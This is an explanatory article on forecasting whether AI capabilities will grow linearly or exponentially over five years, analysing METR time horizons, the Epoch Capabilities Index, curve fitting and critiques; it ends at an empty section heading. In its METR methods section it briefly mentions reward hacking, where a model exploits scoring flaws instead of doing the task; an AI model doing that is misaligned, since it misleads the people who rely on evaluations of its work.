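# Linear or exponential growth in AI capabilities over the next five years: how forecasters decide which trend to expect

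## What linear and exponential growth mean for AI capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since about 2019, and forecasters disagree about what path progress will take through about 2031. Some expect gains of roughly the same size every year. Others expect performance to multiply by a steady factor each year, or expect the factor itself to rise because AI systems will do more of the research that produces their successors. Still others think progress will slow and level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, point out that such forecasts already influence public policy and people's choices about education and careers.

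"Linear" and "exponential" describe how a number changes over time. To apply either word to AI, a forecaster needs a number that represents how capable a system is. Forecasters use several such numbers, which do not all change in the same way.

### Measures of AI progress

The simplest measure of AI capability is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with an agreed method of marking. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and a model that solves half of them scores 50%. A benchmark is informative only over a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models come so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. A benchmark also fails to separate models that are too weak to solve any of its tasks. GPT-2,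 a language model from 2019, was much better than its predecessor, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath.

Computing power, or compute, is an input to a model, usually measured as the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out during training. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Forecasters often multiply compute by the efficiency gains from better methods and call the product effective compute. Either quantity can grow exponentially while capability grows faster or slower, so a trend in compute is not enough to establish the trend in capability.

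METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced a measure of ability with a familiar unit. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

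P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which has a horizon of 4 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person 4 minutes.

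An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with that horizon cannot do every eight-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that they have clear criteria for success, and that the human times are those of a newcomer without an established employee's background knowledge.

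Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, takes another approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index rests on the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted one equation to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit the scores. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

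### Five shapes of growth

Let y be the measured quantity and t the time. Forecasters of AI mostly argue about five shapes.

| Shape | Formula | What happens over equal periods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | y rises by the same amount |
| Exponential | y = a · 2^(t/d) | y multiplies by the same factor; d is the doubling time |
| Superexponential | for example y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | the factor itself increases, so the doubling time shrinks |
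| S-curve (sigmoid) | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − tₘ))) | y multiplies at first, then approaches the ceiling L in ever smaller steps |
| Plateau | y ≈ L | y changes little or not at all |

Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log y = log a + (log 2/d)t, the equation of a straight line, so charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each gridline is a fixed multiple of the one below. METR's trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date, and its slope gives the doubling time.

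Superexponential curves can behave very differently in the long run. The formula in the table is hyperbolic, so y grows without limit as t approaches the date t₀ and has no value on that date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes this curve among eight candidates. Another candidate is an exponential in the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the horizon itself a double exponential. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but the horizon remains finite on every date. A forecaster can therefore expect superexponential growth without predicting a date when the measure becomes infinite.

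An S-curve rises fastest at its inflection point, tₘ in the formula, where y reaches half its ceiling. Well before that point, the curve is almost the same as an exponential. This makes S-curves hard to fit in advance. METR notes that when only the early part is available, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

A plateau in AI capability may be the top of an S-curve or a pause. Ge and colleagues describe AI progress as a product of several S-curves, in which a new technique can take over as an older one levels off. On that view, a plateau lasts until the next technique arrives. Benchmark scores can also plateau because models have reached the test's limit. If the best models all score 98%, the flat line doesn't show whether they are still improving.

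### The same progress on different scales

The shape of an AI capability curve depends heavily on what the vertical axis measures. One possible measure is log-odds, the input to the logistic function in both equations above. The odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so a score of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a score of 88% is odds of about 7.4 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If capability on a test rises by one unit of log-odds a year, a model that starts at 50% will score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over the next four years. The yearly gains are 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points, so a plot of the raw score makes progress appear to fade, although capability rose by the same amount each year. In the two years before the model reached 50%, the same steady rise took the score from 12% to 27% and then to 50%, which would have looked like acceleration.

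The ECI and the time horizon stand in a similar relation. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's measurements and found a close fit (R² = 0.85) to the formula

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

with the horizon in minutes. Since C sits in the exponent, every increase of about 0.19 in C doubles the horizon. If C climbs in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and no extra acceleration in the models is needed to produce the upward sweep. On the published ECI scale, Epoch AI put the rate at roughly 5 points per doubling when it launched the index. By that rule, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long.

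"Twice as capable" therefore has no fixed meaning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* equates a seven-month doubling of the time horizon with AI systems becoming more than three times as capable each year, and over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Those multiples are correct for the length of tasks, but by the 5-point rule, the same six years would raise a model's ECI score from 150 to about 201. Percentage differences on the ECI have no fixed meaning either, because they depend on where Epoch put the zero. GPT-5's published score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but on Ho and colleagues' original scale it is between a third and a half higher, depending on the version of Claude.

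### Does capability have a natural unit?

Epoch AI claims only that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its capability scale should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian list among the critics of METR's method, argued in August 2026 that no existing scale deserves even this much trust, because general capability has no natural unit.

Lewis argues that telling linear growth from exponential growth requires a scale on which every step stands for the same amount of capability, just as every degree on a thermometer stands for the same difference in temperature. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero. Benchmark scores meet neither condition. They are decent evidence about which of two models is better, but the test designers' choice of tasks determines whether a given improvement is worth two points or twenty.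 The ECI has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The distances it gives between models depend on the assumption that every benchmark converts capability into scores along the same logistic curve, apart from stretching and shifting. Without that assumption, the ECI's ranking of models would still hold, but its distances would not be meaningful.

Time horizons are measured in hours, which have a true zero and meaningful multiples, but Lewis objects that an hour of human work is not a unit of ability. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. If so, a model that improves in equal steps of difficulty will have an exponentially growing horizon, and the exponential will reflect human work more than AI. Lewis also argues that treating capability as proportional to the horizon leads to an absurd result. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus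 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, so that single upgrade would have added more capability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The same would be true of any measure that more than doubles between two releases.

Defenders of the time horizon can accept most of this and still keep the measure. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labour, done in sequence, that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and values it as an intuitive comparison with people. Nguyen and Fithian likewise think the key idea is to tie ability to an outside scale, and they regard the ECI as harder to interpret because it lacks one. Few people could explain what an ECI of 190 would mean, but a task that takes a person a month is easy to picture. An employer or a regulator has reason to care when AI can do such a task, whatever the true difference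 in ability between a one-week and a one-month horizon.

This reply seems right but incomplete, because a longer time horizon translates only loosely into practical usefulness. METR cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each repair takes more human labour. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions the concept itself: if horizon length measured the ability to get things done, it should also describe differences between people, and it is hard to see what it would mean for Isaac Newton to have had a longer horizon than his colleagues. This objection counts against using the horizon to measure talent, but it has less force against using it as a rough guide to which pieces of work a machine can take over.

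Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, and estimated how hard each task is for AI separately from how long it takes a person. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises with length, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises nearly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. For software tasks of the lengths tested, apart from this known exception, counting doublings is therefore a fair approximation to counting equal steps in difficulty, and a much better one than counting hours.

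### Five years from a 12-hour horizon

The following example is arithmetic, not a forecast. It starts from a time horizon of 12 hours, a round figure within the range that METR's tasks can still measure, and applies different growth rules for 60 months. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so a working year is about 2,000 hours. The S-curve's ceiling of 1,000 hours is arbitrary.

| Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
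|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 12 hours a year | 24 hours | 36 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Double every 7 months | 39 hours | 129 hours | 424 hours | about 4,600 hours |
| Double every 4 months | 96 hours | 768 hours | about 6,100 hours | about 390,000 hours |
| Start at 4 months; each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 125 hours | about 5,000 hours | about 45 million hours | no value |
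| S-curve, doubling every 4 months at first, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 89 hours | 437 hours | 861 hours | 997 hours |

If the doubling time is seven months, five years contain about 8.6 doublings, which multiply the starting value by 380 and bring it to a little over two working years. If the doubling time is four months, there are 15 doublings, which multiply the starting value by 32,768 and bring it to nearly 200 working years. Shortening the doubling time by three months therefore makes the result 86 times larger.

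In the superexponential case the first doubling takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.24. These times form a geometric series, and although it has infinitely many terms its sum is finite:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

About 22 doublings fit into the first 36 months. Infinitely many more fall in the last four, and the formula is undefined after month 40. A system with finite capability could still have an infinite time horizon. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", assumes by default that growth in time horizons will become superexponential, because AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. If a system succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, its 50% time horizon is infinite. Such a system could still have room to improve, but its time horizon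 would no longer be a useful measure of its capability.

After one year, the S-curve reaches 89 hours and the four-month exponential reaches 96. METR puts the usual error in its estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, so measurements in that first year could not distinguish the two curves. By the fifth year, the exponential is almost 400 times as high as the S-curve.

The linear rule also implies slower progress than it may seem to. Adding 12 hours a year doubles the horizon in the first year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. At 5 ECI points per doubling, that amounts to about 13 points in five years, compared with 43 if the horizon doubles every seven months and 75 if it doubles every four. By Epoch AI's measurements, the ECI frontier recently rose 14 points in a single year. A forecast of "linear progress" therefore means a continuation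 of the recent trend if it refers to the ECI at that pace, but a sharp slowdown if it refers to the time horizon.

The large numbers in the table are also far beyond what researchers can test. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. Even the meaning of a three-year horizon is unsettled. METR asks whether such a system could replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone, and has no tasks to distinguish the two.

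### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast of linear or exponential growth must therefore specify the quantity being measured. "The time horizon" is too vague, because the horizon depends on the required success rate and the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. The forecast must also specify the scale, because a horizon that grows linearly on a logarithmic scale grows exponentially in hours.

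The forecast period matters because linear and exponential growth separate slowly. Over one doubling, a straight line and an exponential with the same endpoints never differ by more than about 6%, which is far too little to detect. Over five years, the linear rule and the seven-month doubling in the example differ by a factor of more than 60. A forecaster also has to state whether the prediction assumes that no government or company deliberately slows development. If it does, growth that flattens because of a treaty doesn't refute the prediction.

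A complete forecast might be that, from December 2026 to December 2031, the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks will grow exponentially, with a doubling time between four and seven months, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. This is specific enough for people who expect a plateau or an acceleration to disagree with it. To find out who was right, somebody will have to build tasks that take people months or years.

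## Trends fitted to test results

A forecaster can plot past test results against the models' release dates, fit a curve and extend it. The method needs no theory of why models improve, so forecasters who use it get no warning when the causes of improvement change. The two series of results that cover enough years to be useful are METR's time horizons and the indices that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Both have risen faster since about 2024. Forecasts for the next five years depend heavily on whether that was a single shift to a higher steady rate or the rate will keep rising. Some of the change may come from the tests rather than the models.

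### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR's task set has contained 228 tasks since January 2026, grouped into 79 families of similar problems. The tasks range from looking up a fact to doing work that takes a person more than a day. The Decoder gives two examples from the middle of the range: training a classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberately misleading pictures, which takes about four hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

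To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI models and asked them to work as fast as they could. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task typically had about four human attempts. METR discarded the failures and took the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). A single very slow attempt affects this mean less than it would affect an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successes or no usable attempts, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

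METR gives an AI model six attempts at each task. The model works through software that provides tools and returns the results of its actions. METR limits the model's time and the amount of text it may process. Automated checks and human reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring program instead of doing the task.

METR next fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. Written in terms of odds, the curve is simple:

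odds of success = (h/t)^β

As before, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, doubling the human time for a task halves the odds of success, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.5, the odds fall more slowly as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of three hours if β is 1, or 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

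A model with a 50% success rate usually succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern throughout the data. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks have lengths close to it.

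### How fast the horizon has grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, introduced the horizon measure in March 2025. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted those results much better than a straight line in hours, and also better than a hyperbola.

METR revised its tasks in January 2026, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, the marking had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The long-run trend stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

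| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run doubling time could hardly have changed, because METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the revised tasks and kept their old estimates. The trend since 2023 became steeper, because the new tasks lowered the estimates at its start and raised those at its end. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new doubling time is within the old margin of error, but a shift of 34 days is still notable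 because the two task sets overlap so much. A different reasonable choice of tasks could presumably change the doubling time by a similar amount.

A steady exponential has the same doubling time whatever the starting date. METR's estimate of the doubling time falls from 196 to 131 to 89 days as the starting date moves forward, so a single exponential does not describe the whole period well. Either a sudden change to a faster exponential or superexponential growth would produce this pattern. The later figures also depend on few models. Only 11 of the models in the revised estimates set a record when they came out, and METR gives no margin of error for the trend since 2024.

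Estimates for individual models became less certain as the models' horizons approached the length of the longest tasks. The first five estimates below date from January 2026 and the last two from that spring.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
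| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports the interval for Opus 4.6 and attributes its width to the task set, which has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and which models could already almost complete. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the model fails. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the interval runs from no improvement on the earlier model's horizon of about five hours to a 13-fold increase.

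These intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is better. They describe how far an estimate might move if METR replaced all its tasks with new ones, but an easier or harder set would move every model's estimate in the same direction. A larger worry for the trend is that METR measured the newest models least precisely, and those models have the most influence on any apparent acceleration.

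METR added a data point for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on 8 May 2026 and noted that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It published no further points for six months because it lacked suitable tasks, not because of any sign of slower progress. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already said that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR would have to build longer ones.

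METR resumed the plot on 20 November 2026, after a six-month gap, with a new evaluation published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially, as measured on tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set. It was therefore a mistake to read the gap as a plateau.

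### Errors in the human times

METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 have estimated times. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose that the true time is related to METR's recorded time by

true time = c · (recorded time)^γ

If γ is 1, every recorded time is wrong by the same factor c, so all horizons shift by that factor but the doubling time does not change. If γ is below 1, METR has overestimated long tasks more than short ones, and the true doubling time is the published one divided by γ. With γ at 0.8, the doubling time since 2023 would be 164 days instead of 131. That would require METR to have overestimated 16-hour tasks by about four times as much as one-minute tasks, which is a large error but not an absurd one for tasks that nobody has timed. If METR overestimated only the longest tasks, only the newest models'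 horizons would be inflated, and steady growth would look like acceleration.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) replaces METR's fixed human completion times with uncertain ones and carries the uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation tested. The horizons are less certain, because an error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would change all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, since the people who would have needed longest are often the ones who give up.

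ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short for a typical professional, γ is above 1, and the horizon has grown faster than METR's plot shows. Errors in the human times could therefore make growth look either faster or slower than it was. The reanalysis makes it unlikely that ordinary variation among the people METR hired created the exponential, but it is no substitute for measured times on the longest tasks.

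Nguyen and Fithian examined another assumption, that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all the models. To test it, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The flexible version predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The curve departed from a straight line mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a model needs only a small improvement to go from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones.

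The flat region probably does not explain any of the acceleration, even though the leading models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025. METR's method assumes that the region does not exist, so the horizons it plots jump less there than they should. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's underlying ability directly and rescaled the results, they almost exactly reproduced METR's plot (R² = 0.996). The bend in METR's plot is therefore also a bend in estimated ability, at least on these 228 tasks.

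The finding is a stronger objection to long extrapolations. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the relationship between task length and difficulty to stay roughly straight for tasks longer than a day. Difficulty might level off again, letting models move quickly from one-week to one-month tasks, or it might climb steeply. METR's standard fit would not show either change.

### Combining many benchmarks

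The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of human times by taking its scale from the benchmarks themselves, using an equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to scores on 38 of them. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one test with another. To fix the units, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

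The fit does not use release dates or training compute. When Ho and colleagues plotted the scores against time, the leading models' scores still rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 to 16 points on the published ECI scale. Under their conversion formula, it corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year, close to METR's revised figure for the period since 2023. Ho and colleagues calibrated the formula using METR's horizons, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two figures were independent.

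A single number also hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better than expected from their index scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The choice of benchmarks determines how much such strengths count toward the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its influence without testing anything new.

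Ho and colleagues then looked for a change in the rate by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was April 2024, with a slope of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. By their formula, the doubling time of the horizon fell from about 6.4 months to 3.3.

Ho and colleagues also tested the procedure on artificial data, which is rare in this field. When they simulated a doubling in the rate of progress, the procedure usually detected it within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under the worst conditions. Even if the procedure never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise a 50% probability of acceleration to only about 72%. The historical data also showed a 1.95-fold increase, just short of their twofold threshold. The breakpoint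 they found would be weak evidence of acceleration on its own, but it is a reason to look more closely.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI ran a more demanding test in April 2026. A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted results that were not used to fit it. The test used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs. The table gives the formulas for the eight curves, where y is the measure and t is time in years.

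| Curve | Formula | Could it show slower growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | two straight lines | Yes |
| Line with at most one break | one or two slopes | Yes |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | No |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | No |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | No |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | No |
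| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024, then used each curve to predict the results of later models. It added the next result to the data, fitted the curves again and repeated this until no results were left. It scored the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One version filled in values for the days between releases, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

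Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index accelerated compared with a straight line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models began at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the time-horizon measure, a line two to three times as steep means the doubling time is a third to a half as long.

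On WeirdML, one straight line made the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused their recent training on. It also warns that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change.

In the winning pair of lines, progress on each measure is linear again after the jump. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so for that measure a straight line means exponential growth, now at a faster rate. Continuing acceleration would require one of the curved alternatives, several of which did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch AI therefore says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Curves with almost equal errors over six months can differ greatly after five years.

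The best-fitting curve also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model in September 2024. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have divided models into these two groups, and would have extended a line that soon proved too low. When Ho and colleagues extended the ECI trend from September 2024, it also slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Even a trend that has held for years does not show whether another change in method will come, or whether it would raise the rate again.

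None of the eight curves is an S-curve, and Epoch AI's constraints on five of them ruled out any slowing, so the test was better suited to finding acceleration than a plateau. It could still have detected a slowdown, because the separate lines and the line with a break both allowed a slower second slope, but the second slope was steeper in both. This is good evidence that progress on the three measures had not begun to slow by early 2026. It is little evidence for or against a later ceiling, and at least one analyst has fitted an S-curve to METR's data.

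Later evidence suggests that progress has sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared recent progress at the company with earlier progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Since the earlier period lies almost entirely after the April 2024 breakpoint, this would be a second acceleration, which a fit of two straight lines would not have predicted. However, the evidence covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the figure.

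### Could the tests have produced the acceleration?

METR's horizon and the ECI both accelerated in 2024, but the two measures are only partly independent. They include many of the same models, and both give great weight to programming and mathematics or closely related work. Both also use a logistic curve to convert successes into a capability scale. A flaw common to the two measures could therefore produce the same acceleration in each.

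Such a flaw is most likely in the hardest tests. METR has few long tasks, and most of its human completion times for them are estimates. Ho and colleagues have few good scores on the newest benchmarks, and think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. A model that starts to solve tasks whose difficulty is overestimated will seem to have improved more than it has. On both scales, this error would affect the latest models most and push the end of the curve upwards. The error in the ECI can shrink as more models solve the hard benchmarks, but the newest benchmarks will always have too little data.

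Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the objection about unequal units to claims about trends. If the step from 140 to 150 on the ECI represents less real improvement than the step from 120 to 130, steady progress will appear to accelerate as models reach the upper range, even if every score is accurate. The close agreement between METR's plot and Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates does not answer the objection, because both rely on the same assumption about units.

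Epoch AI built the WeirdML index with nearly the same logistic method and still got a straight line, so the method does not make every series appear to accelerate. This is evidence against the simplest version of the artefact explanation. The data that Epoch AI adjusted for the timing of releases also showed acceleration, which rules out release timing as the cause. ErnestScribbler's results make errors in measured human times an unlikely explanation for METR's part of the pattern. Two changes made around 2024, when the acceleration began, could explain it. Companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries many solutions and the successful ones are reinforced, and they let models use more computing power on each answer.

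This evidence makes it more likely than not that models really began to improve faster at the kinds of tasks in these tests. The size of the change is much less certain. Epoch AI cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of spending more on each answer, because both arrived within a few months of each other. Gains that depend on higher spending continue only while spending keeps rising.

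### Work that is hard to check

The more serious limit is that these trends cover only some kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which it found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. Reinforcement learning works well in these fields because a computer can check whether a program runs or an answer is correct. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction.

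METR's November 2026 evaluation included tasks of this second sort, and models did worse on them. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised by the weak results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports similarly weak results on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores, all fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

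Results like these show that models are less capable at such work, but forecasters need to know how fast they are improving. A model can improve quickly and still fall short of a fixed standard. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, though at very different levels of ability, which would mean that ability at other work grows in the same way but later.

That reading depends on task length being a good guide to difficulty, and in some fields it is not. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video, and the same finding by Matthias Mertens and colleagues across a broad range of economically useful tasks. In the equation for the odds of success, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds on every task by 2^β. If β is 1, a 50% success rate rises to 67%, but if β is 0.25,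 because length has little to do with success, it rises only to 54%. Success rates would then improve quite gradually even if the horizon doubled every four months.

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts two patterns of progress. METR's results suggest surges, in which models go within a few years from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding. The MIT research found a different pattern in thousands of workers' evaluations of ordinary labour-market tasks. Both patterns can hold at once in different kinds of work, so a forecaster who applies METR's doubling time to the whole economy is assuming that surges will happen throughout it.

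*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their models' performance on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the projection, which applies a formula to models far beyond those METR had measured when Ho and colleagues fitted it. The rest is roughly what one would expect from METR's finding that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it.

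A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would reach the projected level about 20 months later, and the exponential forecast would only need its date moved back. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon for real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a separate growth rate. If the difference lasts through 2027, however, the doubling times from METR's tasks will be a poor guide to how quickly AI takes over research work.

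## S-curves and the record of earlier technologies

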